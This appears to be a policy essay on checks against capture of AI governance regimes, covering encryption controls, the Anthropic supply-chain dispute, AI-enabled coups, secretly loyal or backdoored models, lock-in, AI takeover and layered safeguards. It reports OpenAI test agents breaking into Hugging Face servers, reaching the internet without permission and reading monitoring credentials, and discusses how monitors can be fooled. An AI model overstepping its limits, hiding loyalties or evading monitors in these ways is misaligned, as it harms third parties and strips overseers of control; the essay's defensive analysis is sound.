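The American controls on encryption were public from the start. The government treated strong encryption software as a weapon that companies needed a license to export, and usually allowed only weak versions with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student cracked one in eight days. Officials also proposed backdoors that would have let the government read private messages.

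In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years under the Arms Export Control Act before dropping the case in January 1996. By then Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. A judge ruled in 1996 that the code was protected speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one.

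The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case but never settled the question. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would drop most of the controls, and the new rules took effect the following January. The reversal came almost five years after Bernstein filed his lawsuit and about nine years after the release of PGP.

American software companies, which were losing sales, also pushed against the controls. By mid-1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. Because the controls no longer kept strong encryption from many people, they were easier to give up. An AI licensing regime that still worked well would be harder to challenge on those grounds, even if the government were abusing it.

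The officials who ran the export controls would have denied abusing them, since they wanted foreign messages to stay readable and the law existed for such purposes. But their policy did lasting damage. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules changed, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export keys, which let attackers break supposedly secure connections.

In their 2026 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe restrictions on encryption that the United States eventually rolled back. They also describe surveillance powers that the country accepted, when terrorist bombings after the invention of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance apparatus. They fear that AI controls would grow in the same way, with each new dual-use technology becoming a reason for more.

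### The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

A dispute that began in 2026 is testing whether courts will check state pressure on an AI company. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two because it believed Claude was not safe for either purpose.

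According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

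Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. No American company had received the label before.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the government had acted under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, less than a month after the ban. Her order left the department free to switch to other AI suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). In Washington, three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against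 judicial management of military AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had misapplied the law. The government's rationale rested entirely on a four-page memorandum, which Under Secretary Emil Michael had written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Government lawyers no longer argued that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The day after the designation became final, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

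On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. They also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and not because of its views on AI regulation.

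The government also worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Michael's memorandum cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign of that risk, but Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Thayer (2026) defends the department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but an essential supplier can't keep control over lawful military uses of its product.

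Much of the disagreement is about what follows from the unpredictability of AI models. Lin reasoned that it applied to every supplier and so gave no reason to single out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough. On their view, a department that can't inspect a model's workings has to be able to choose whom it trusts, but a government can lose trust in any company that refuses its requests.

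In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering deliberate subversion, such as sabotage, but not a supplier openly enforcing limits that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Under her judgment, the government may not enforce the ban on federal use or the order telling contractors to shun the company. But the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree, since it has overturned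 panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). As of early December there was no public sign of a decision. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction was also open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Courts have checked the broadest penalties, and the first relief came within weeks, but they have not stopped the department from excluding a supplier for refusing its terms. The lawsuits can protect Anthropic's business, but even a complete victory wouldn't secure the limits it wanted on military AI, because the military could still buy another company's model without the two restrictions. A smaller developer that couldn't afford two lawsuits and months of lost contracts might have given in before any judge heard the case.

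### When reversal removes protection

People can undo a regime that works by the same means they use to undo an abuse. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

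The order's reporting rules ended without a vote in Congress or a court case. Supporters lost a source of information about dangerous models, while opponents thought the order burdened developers for little benefit. The loss was reversible, like the repeal of a licensing law, and only partial, since the government's AI testing center survived and now operates as CAISI. By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were discussing rumors of a new executive order on voluntary tests before release.

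A law is harder to repeal than an executive order. Suppose each election brings a 30 percent chance that a new administration will revoke an order, but only a 10 percent chance that a law will be repealed. The order would then have about a 34 percent chance of surviving three elections, and the law about 73 percent. But a law that set up a licensing board would be just as hard to repeal if the board were captured.

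Legislators can reduce this conflict by making some parts of a regime easier to repeal than others. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law alone but lets a simple majority of parliament end it. An AI law could likewise let a simple majority cancel emergency powers, such as seizing a model or shutting down a developer, while making the duty to guard model weights harder to repeal. The most dangerous powers would then be the easiest to take away from a faction that captured the regime, as long as the legislature could still meet.

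## How advanced AI could make capture permanent

When people undid a capture or an abuse, the rulers had depended on human staff, some of whom resisted. KGB officers declined to storm the Russian parliament, South Korean troops did not drag legislators out of their chamber, and a contractor copied NSA documents. These cases may be a poor guide to rulers whose soldiers, clerks and analysts are AI systems.

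Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, so these people keep some power. AI could end that dependence if it surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that do physical work. In April 2025, when they wrote, such AI was far beyond anything in use, but many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

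Refusal matters because coups depend on what soldiers expect. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Few soldiers want to fight their own army or end up on the losing side, so most go along with whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know how many others agree with them. Officers who win still need a functioning society. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which dissatisfaction was so widespread that the leaders handed power to a more democratic government.

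### AI workers loyal to one leader

A head of state could openly demand that the government's AI obey them. Suppose tension with a rival country is rising and the army is replacing soldiers with robots. The president argues that weapons should follow the commander-in-chief's orders, and that no drone has ever checked whether a strike was legal. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first if they conflict. Davidson thinks this might be legal in the United States, though contrary to the intent of the Constitution, whose framers never imagined a robot army.

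A president with such an army could carry out a coup without announcing it. They could ignore one court ruling and then another, and send robots to clear the streets when people protested.

AI workers loyal to the leader would not refuse the leader's orders, and replacing people with them would also weaken most other ways of reversing capture. A court order or an impeachment takes effect only if officials carry it out, and AI officials would do so only if their instructions put the law above the leader. Strikes lose their effect when AI can do the strikers' jobs. Elections become unreliable if the leader's AI counts the votes. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies also has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much as governments with large oil revenues tend to be less accountable. Journalists could still report all this, but their reports would add little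 because the leader is acting openly.

The leader might not need to automate the whole army. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Making robots stand down when their orders are unclear, a seemingly safe design, would leave the loyal robots unopposed during a coup.

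Forethought recommends training AI to refuse illegal orders. That would help against a president who breaks the law, but not against abuse that the law permits, such as the surveillance that Congress legalized in 2008. Another drawback, which Davidson acknowledges, is that a country that automates its army and government decides in advance which side its AI will take in a constitutional crisis, whereas human officials can decide when the crisis comes. This includes crises in which most people support the illegal side, such as a popular declaration of independence.

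### Hidden loyalties

Developers could also train AI that appears to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. Forethought thinks AI company executives are the most likely to do this. A chief executive might replace human researchers with obedient AI, then order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor, and the company would eventually sell these models to the military.

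This scheme would escape exposure, because no human accomplice could leak it. Elections, courts and legislatures would seem to work normally until the loyal systems acted, so nobody would see a reason to use those institutions against the plotter. The scheme could go undetected for years.

However, Davidson sees large technical obstacles. The executive would have to hide the training records and old copies of the model, since a better test might reveal the loyalty years later. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't steer drones itself, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialized systems and make all of them controllable by the executive, while military contractors reviewed the designs.

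*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an early test of how well auditors can detect secret loyalties, using models of three sizes built to be secretly loyal to a particular party. Audits that examined only the models' behavior mostly missed the loyalty. Auditors who knew whom the models served did better but still found it infrequently. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the examples that had planted the loyalty. A company could use such monitoring to catch an outsider or a junior employee who had tampered with the data. But an executive who ordered the tampering might also control the monitoring, so someone outside the executive's authority would also need to see the data.

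Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish hidden loyalties from simple backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase. Backdoors are already practical. In an experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In June 2026 they judged that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf, but might gain them soon. They also found the main defenses underdeveloped, from securing the computers used for training to monitoring models in use.

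A hidden loyalty does not have to end in permanent capture. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese spies planting a backdoor in a coding model that most American companies use. Researchers discover it nine months later, and the country has to rewrite vast amounts of software because nobody can tell which code is safe. The damage is enormous, but the American government is still in charge and can organize the repair. If the spies had used those nine months to take control of the army, discovering the backdoor might have made no difference.

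### Exclusive access to powerful capabilities

A few people might also keep the strongest AI for themselves. Rising costs could drive out competitors, AI that speeds up AI research could widen the leader's advantage, or a government could merge the developers for security. Executives or officials in the remaining project could demand unrestricted use, citing productivity or national security, while AI replaced the researchers who now need access for their work. Rules meant to keep a dangerous model from terrorists might then also exclude judges, legislators and auditors.

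A group with such access could use it to plan political campaigns, find loopholes in constitutional safeguards or break into military robots. If one project's AI had designed most of those robots, they might share the same flaws. The group could also build weapons in automated factories, with no workers to report it. It would outmatch its opponents in elections, courts and parliaments, and journalists would have fewer witnesses. Other countries would have less influence over a state whose weapons were far ahead of theirs.

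Davidson finds it much less clear that exclusive access would be enough on its own to take power. He told AXRP that the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to find a political argument or technical trick that would get loyal AI into the army and government. Taking power without loyal AI in those institutions might require secret factories and entirely new weapons, a scenario that assumes far more about what AI can do.

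The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a mild case of exclusive access, because Anthropic shared the model but alone chose who could use it. Forethought favors giving hacking capabilities first to those who protect critical systems, provided that several parties monitor their use.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar argued that gradual changes could leave a small elite effectively controlling political and economic decisions. In that case there might be no single order for a court to strike down or a soldier to refuse. One measure she favors is giving several branches of government the best AI systems.

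Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely any of this is. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, permanent or not, at about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up".

### How AI could preserve an institution's goals

A ruler with loyal AI could still die, change their mind or be succeeded by someone with other ideas. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove these causes of change. They conclude that an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

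The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Suppose it stores them in several places, each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in any year, and once a year the institution repairs damaged copies to match the majority. The chance of losing the original goals within a century is 63 percent with one copy and 3 percent with three. With eleven copies, the chance of losing them within a million years is about 0.04 percent.

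People can reinterpret a text even when its exact wording is preserved, as courts do with constitutions. The institution could therefore also store an AI system that can interpret the text as the founders intended, or a detailed simulation of the founders' brains if that ever becomes possible. It could run the same stored system a thousand years later and ask it new questions.

The institution would also have to check new AI systems for drift in their goals. Suppose each generation's goals differ from the previous generation's by 1 percent, and the institution rejects any system that differs by more than 2 percent. If it compares each system only with its predecessor, they all pass, and after 50 generations the goals could be 50 percent away from the original. If it compares each system with the stored original, it rejects the third generation and could then go back to an earlier version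 and try again.

Finally, the institution would have to enforce its rules. Copies of the same AI could staff the police, the courts and the army, and check one another's work. They wouldn't age or retire, and a rebellion would succeed only if a great many of them changed at once.

The argument combines technical premises with political ones:

| Premise | Kind | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The stored goals stay intact | Technical | Little, since error correction is already routine |
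| AI systems understand the goals and pursue them | Technical | A system may only appear to do so |
| Checks catch any successor that drifts | Technical | A successor may behave well only during tests |
| AI can do all the work the institution's power depends on | Technical | Robots would have to match people at physical work |
| The institution can defeat or deter every rival | Political | Other states and companies may resist |
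| Its founders want permanence and agree on the goals | Political | They may quarrel or leave a way to change course |

In their premise about rivals, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. A faction that captures one country's AI project has no such agreement and would have to gain dominance while others tried to stop it. But it wouldn't need to hold power for a million years, since a century would outlast almost everyone alive at the time of the capture.

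### Rivals, doubtful loyalty and internal splits

Other states and companies are the most obvious obstacle to permanent capture. In its January 2026 note on world government, Forethought considers how the first AGI project might come to dominate the world. It judges a private company the least likely to succeed, because the company's own government has much more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government project would not face that check, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless they received the model's weights.

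A coalition of governments would be harder for outsiders to stop than a single government, because it would have more military power and might contain the whole chip supply chain. But sharing control makes capture less likely, because the other members could resist any one of them that turned authoritarian. If a faction did capture the whole coalition, it would have fewer powerful opponents left.

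Within one country, even a second developer might make a large difference. Davidson told AXRP that two companies with separately trained models could audit each other's AI for hidden loyalties. One company's AI could control a military robot, and the other's could shut it down. This protection disappears if the companies merge or the same person gains control of both.

Doubts about the AI's loyalty could also deter a coup. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that executives who had planted a hidden loyalty in an AI should worry that it had secret goals of its own. Someone with a comfortable life, he said, might not accept a 5 percent chance of the AI taking control of the world. Davidson replied that a company already willing to deploy its AI widely would have accepted most of that risk. He agreed that the worry would help if companies took it seriously, because a plotter would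 need to deploy the AI faster than a cautious company would.

The plotters may also turn on one another. If three officials seize a project together, each has reason to fear that the AI will end up obeying only one of them. But human allies can bargain only while the leader needs them, and Forethought warns that a leader could eventually replace even close supporters with AI. Splits are therefore most likely to reverse a capture before the leader has finished replacing people with AI.

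### Would a six-month lead be decisive?

These obstacles matter less if the captors' AI is far ahead of everyone else's. In July 2025 Buterin, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how far ahead it would have to be. Buterin had argued that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could at least fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a rival company with trustworthy AI could prepare for any particular attack. But he thought a six-month lead was probably too big, because the stronger AI might find an attack the weaker one hadn't considered, or sabotage its defenses. He would have been more optimistic if several American companies had stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need trustworthy AI, and he expected that making AI trustworthy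 would set a company back by more than three months.

Davidson replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", because both broad physical construction and an AI takeover would take years. He saw this as a reason not to merge all development into one project.

Their disagreement depends largely on how fast the leader can turn better AI into physical force. Suppose two countries build robot factories at the same pace, but one starts six months later. If production doubles every two years, the leader always produces about 19 percent more than the follower, which could probably still defend itself. If production doubles every month, the leader produces 64 times as much. The leader doesn't need factories to get better at hacking and persuasion. If AI makes research ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, so the leader could break into the follower's computers long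 before it had a larger army.

Buterin and Kokotajlo also had different standards for success. Buterin wanted defenses good enough to make an attacker doubt that an attack would work. Kokotajlo objected that even if France could protect its power grid from hackers, it would still have to defeat a huge robot army built by the world's two largest economies. France's survival would not be enough to reverse a capture in another country, but a free France could shelter exiles, keep up the pressure, and develop its own AI.

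The gap of several months between open-weight models and the best closed ones doesn't settle the dispute. Kokotajlo was concerned with competing companies, which may be closer to one another, and with a future period when AI rapidly improves itself. Any existing lead could grow or shrink once that period begins.

Despite these differences, Kokotajlo shared Buterin's worry about racing to build a single dominant AI. He favored international regulation of AGI, which he compared to the UN Security Council.

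### When the AI itself takes control

The AI itself could become the new controller. Developers might wrongly believe they had made a model loyal, and give it more and more responsibility until it no longer needed them. A human coup could lead to the same result. Davidson told AXRP that a president might give an army to AI that only seemed loyal, use it to seize power, and then lose that power to the AI. So unreliable AI doesn't rule out a coup, though it may change who holds power afterward.

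Several AI systems would help only if they didn't cooperate against people. In the discussion that Kokotajlo started, the commenter abramdemski pointed out that Buterin's defenses would come from AI. If the best systems were working together, they could avoid inventing a crucial defense or produce a poor version of it. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of promising defenses and treating it as a warning if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's employees would agree on what such a gap meant.

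Finnveden expected that several disloyal AI systems with no loyal rival would cooperate and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others to people, who could offer a reward and back the promise with contracts and courts. Finnveden thought people would probably not offer enough and might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson hoped for evidence that people could check themselves, such as a record of an AI trying to copy its weights to another computer. The chance that AIs will inform on each other therefore protects people most while they can still understand and verify the evidence.

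An AI that took control would probably be harder to remove than a human ruler. It could copy itself, and it wouldn't grow old or depend on human supporters. But it would need to be sure that the more capable systems it built kept its goals, which is the same problem its developers failed to solve.

### Conditions for permanence and signs to watch

A capture would become permanent if five conditions all held. AI would have to do the work that the captors' power depends on, including the use of force. It would have to obey the captors even when doing so was illegal. The captors would have to reach this point before anyone able to stop them found out and acted. No other state, company or faction could be strong enough to remove them. They would also have to keep their AI's goals and their own succession under control. In an AI takeover, the AI is itself the captor, so the second condition is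 met automatically, but the other four still apply.

AI could both speed up entrenchment and slow recovery. If it shortened the average time to entrenchment from ten years to six months and lengthened the average recovery time from one year to ten, the chance that capture becomes permanent would rise from 9 percent to 95 percent.

Each condition has signs that people could watch for, many of which follow from the safeguards in Forethought's report:

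| Condition | Signs that it is getting closer | Signs that people are preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the essential work | Robots replace whole army or police units | Only human forces may act against citizens |
| AI obeys the captors | Contracts put a leader's orders above the law | Large operations need several people's approval |
| Discovery comes too late | Developers hide what their internal models can do | Outside auditors see the training data, and the law protects whistleblowers |
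| No rival can intervene | One project gains a long lead | The military buys AI from independent developers |
| Goals and succession stay fixed | AI designs its successors without human review | Emergency powers expire, and people approve each new system |

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, but those employees can still refuse an order. A better measure would be the share of government decisions that AI carries out with no person able to stop it.

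Several companies still compete. In April 2025 Forethought counted only three that had ever led a difficult science benchmark: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The same three make the strongest public models as of December 2026. Three is already a small number, but it still allows the kind of mutual auditing that Davidson proposes.

Limits in suppliers' contracts now look like a weaker safeguard than they did in 2025. Forethought hoped then that they would be hard to remove, because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. But a government can drop a supplier that insists on its limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. A law requiring every supplier to impose the same limits would be harder to evade.

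Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They expect the safeguards to work mostly against opportunists, who would seize power only if they found that they easily could. To stop opportunists, the safeguards have to be in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup.

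## Layered safeguards inside the regime

One authority can run many safeguards, so protection under a centralized regime need not depend on a single point, contrary to premise 1 of the objection. An intruder who gets past the first safeguard may still fail at the next. Layers can therefore keep a failure partial, as long as no single event defeats them all.

### What safeguards do

A safeguard can prevent a failure, detect it, contain it or help people recover from it. A developer guarding a model's weights might use one of each:

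| Function | Example | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Split storage: two sites each hold half of the weights, under different administrators | How rarely a theft succeeds |
| Detect | Access logs: a record of everyone who opens the files | The detection lag |
| Contain | A limit on how fast data can leave the system | The share of protection lost |
| Recover | A plan for suspending a model, replacing keys and rebuilding systems | The recovery rate |

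Containment is most relevant to premise 2 because it limits how much protection a failure removes. Detection and recovery are relevant to premise 3 because they improve the controllers' chance of restoring what they lost.

These safeguards work best together. If a data limit makes copying a model take 23 days, a thief has about 9 percent of the file after two days. If someone reading the logs notices the theft by then and cuts the connection, the thief is left with a fragment that won't run.

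Each safeguard also has gaps. Split storage protects stored copies, but a model in use needs all its weights in the chips' memory. Logs help only if somebody reads them, and a large company produces far more entries than its staff can read. Anthropic (2026) has therefore set a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development and having AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders, whether human or AI. Suspending a model doesn't stop a thief who already has a copy from using it.

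### The chance that every layer fails

Suppose a regime has four layers of safeguards, and each fails to stop an intruder 10 percent of the time. If the layers fail independently of one another, the chance that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

Layered safeguards are rarely independent in practice, so one event can defeat several at once. This is called a common-cause failure. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 near Jakarta, although the aircraft could fly on far fewer. The failure was total but reversible, because the engines restarted after the plane had descended out of the ash cloud.

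Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that a layer fails, n the number of layers, and β (beta) the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause that defeats every layer. The shared cause then strikes with a chance of βp, and each layer fails for reasons of its own with a chance of (1 − β)p. So

chance that all layers fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

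With four layers, a 10 percent failure rate for each and a β of 10 percent, the probability that all four fail together is 0.01 + 0.09^4, or about 1 in 100. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each layer's failures, but it makes joint failure about 100 times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently.

| Number of layers | Independent | β = 10% | β = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
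| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 0.20% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

If β stays at 10 percent, adding layers beyond the third barely reduces the risk. With four layers, reducing β from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts the risk to about a ninth.

These figures describe a single attempt. An intruder who had to beat four independent layers in the same attempt would need 10,000 attempts on average, but one who keeps the progress from earlier attempts needs about ten per layer, or 40 in all. Detection prevents this gradual progress if the defenders remove the intruder and close the openings, so that the next attempt has to start from the beginning.

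### Shared causes in an AI project

An AI project's safeguards could share several causes of failure. The same leaders set the budgets for all of them and may cut them all in the same bad year. One software supplier may provide both the login system and the tool that detects suspicious logins, so a single flaw could let an intruder in undetected. Staff who share a culture may all come to regard the same warning as routine.

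An AI model that does all the monitoring is a newer shared cause of failure. If a company uses one model to read access logs, check employees' messages and review other models' actions, an intruder who learns to fool that model defeats all three checks. The risk is greater if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, because the two may have the same blind spots or even the same hidden goals. A monitor from another developer would probably share fewer of them.

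Shared causes of failure can be hard to see on a diagram of the system. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman gives the example of the DC-10 airliner. It had three hydraulic lines so that the crew could still steer if one broke, but an accident destroyed the one part of the fuselage that all three passed through.

### The nuclear missile flight of 2007

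On August 30, 2007, an American B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody on board knew about the warheads. The Air Force was moving old missiles between the bases, and staff at Minot were supposed to remove the warheads first. They had changed which missiles would go but had not updated the list that the crews used, so a crew collected six missiles that still had their warheads.

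Four groups should have caught the mistake but did not: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. An officer from the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008). The bomber then stood at Barksdale for nine hours. The crew that came to unload it followed the procedure and found the warheads, which had been missing for 36 hours without anyone noticing.

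If the four checks had been independent and each had failed 10 percent of the time, all four would have failed together only once in 10,000 flights. But the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Pentagon's advisers on the Defense Science Board, traced the failures to habits that the crews shared. The first check should take about 45 minutes, but to save time the crews had begun hitching up the trailer before the check was finished. Minot had replaced orange cones and multiple signs with a single sheet of paper. Crews no longer signed for each bomber weapon by serial number, and some did not think that "verify" meant a physical check.

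The board also blamed a decline in attention to nuclear work since the end of the Cold War. Inspections might have served as another safeguard, but they had become so limited that Minot passed all of them.

Every check at Minot failed, but the Air Force recovered the warheads because the crew at Barksdale checked the missiles. The recovery was complete because warheads, unlike a model's weights, can't be copied. The Air Force suspended Minot's bomb wing from nuclear missions, temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties and banned the storage of armed and unarmed missiles in the same building.

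### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, 2026

Layered safeguards also failed together in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The danger came from the models that the safeguards were supposed to contain, mostly an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nobody had stolen the models or captured the company.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits the discovery to a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine activity. Its staff closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

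Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers, although people inside the company had seen warning signs for weeks.

| Date | What someone noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning's significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 alert |
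| June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | A second alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face found the intruders | It removed them and secured its systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity on its own network | OpenAI began stopping the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day |

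Detection tools worked several times, but a warning shortens the detection lag only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. Almost eight weeks passed between the first observation and the day OpenAI recognized what its agents had done. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. An alarm about hacking is also easy to explain away while a hacking test is running.

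Once OpenAI understood the problem, it blocked the test and cut the test machines off from outside networks. By July 23 it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and it had locked the weights away. Six days later it found another version of the model still running. A plan for suspending a model therefore needs a complete list of its copies.

OpenAI removed several layers of protection with one decision when it switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test, and that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. However, OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran these tests.

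The monitoring was also at risk. The agents had read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An intruder with those credentials might have tried to disable the monitoring that eventually raised the alarm. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal and extra protection for those controls.

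The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. But OpenAI (2026) described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding the test's solutions, and agents that wanted to do harm could have used the same access to cause much more damage. The layer that stopped them at Hugging Face belonged to another company, so OpenAI can't take credit for it.

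### How extra safeguards can reduce safety

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. His three reasons also apply to other safeguards.

Adding a component can create a new way for the whole system to be destroyed. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of a jet engine that catches fire and brings down the aircraft, which he assumes happens in 40 percent of engine failures. If each engine had a 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple, the chance of a crash would be 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 percent with two, 11.5 percent with three and 15.1 percent with four.

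In the beta-factor model, extra layers eventually stop helping, but in Sagan's example they do harm because each extra engine adds a danger of its own. An extra guard can also add a danger, because he may be working for the thieves. Each engineer who can read a project's logs is one more person a spy could bribe, and a monitoring tool with access to everything gives the same access to anyone who takes it over.

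Sagan's second reason is that people take less care when they expect others to do the checking, which he calls social shirking. Norman suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft.

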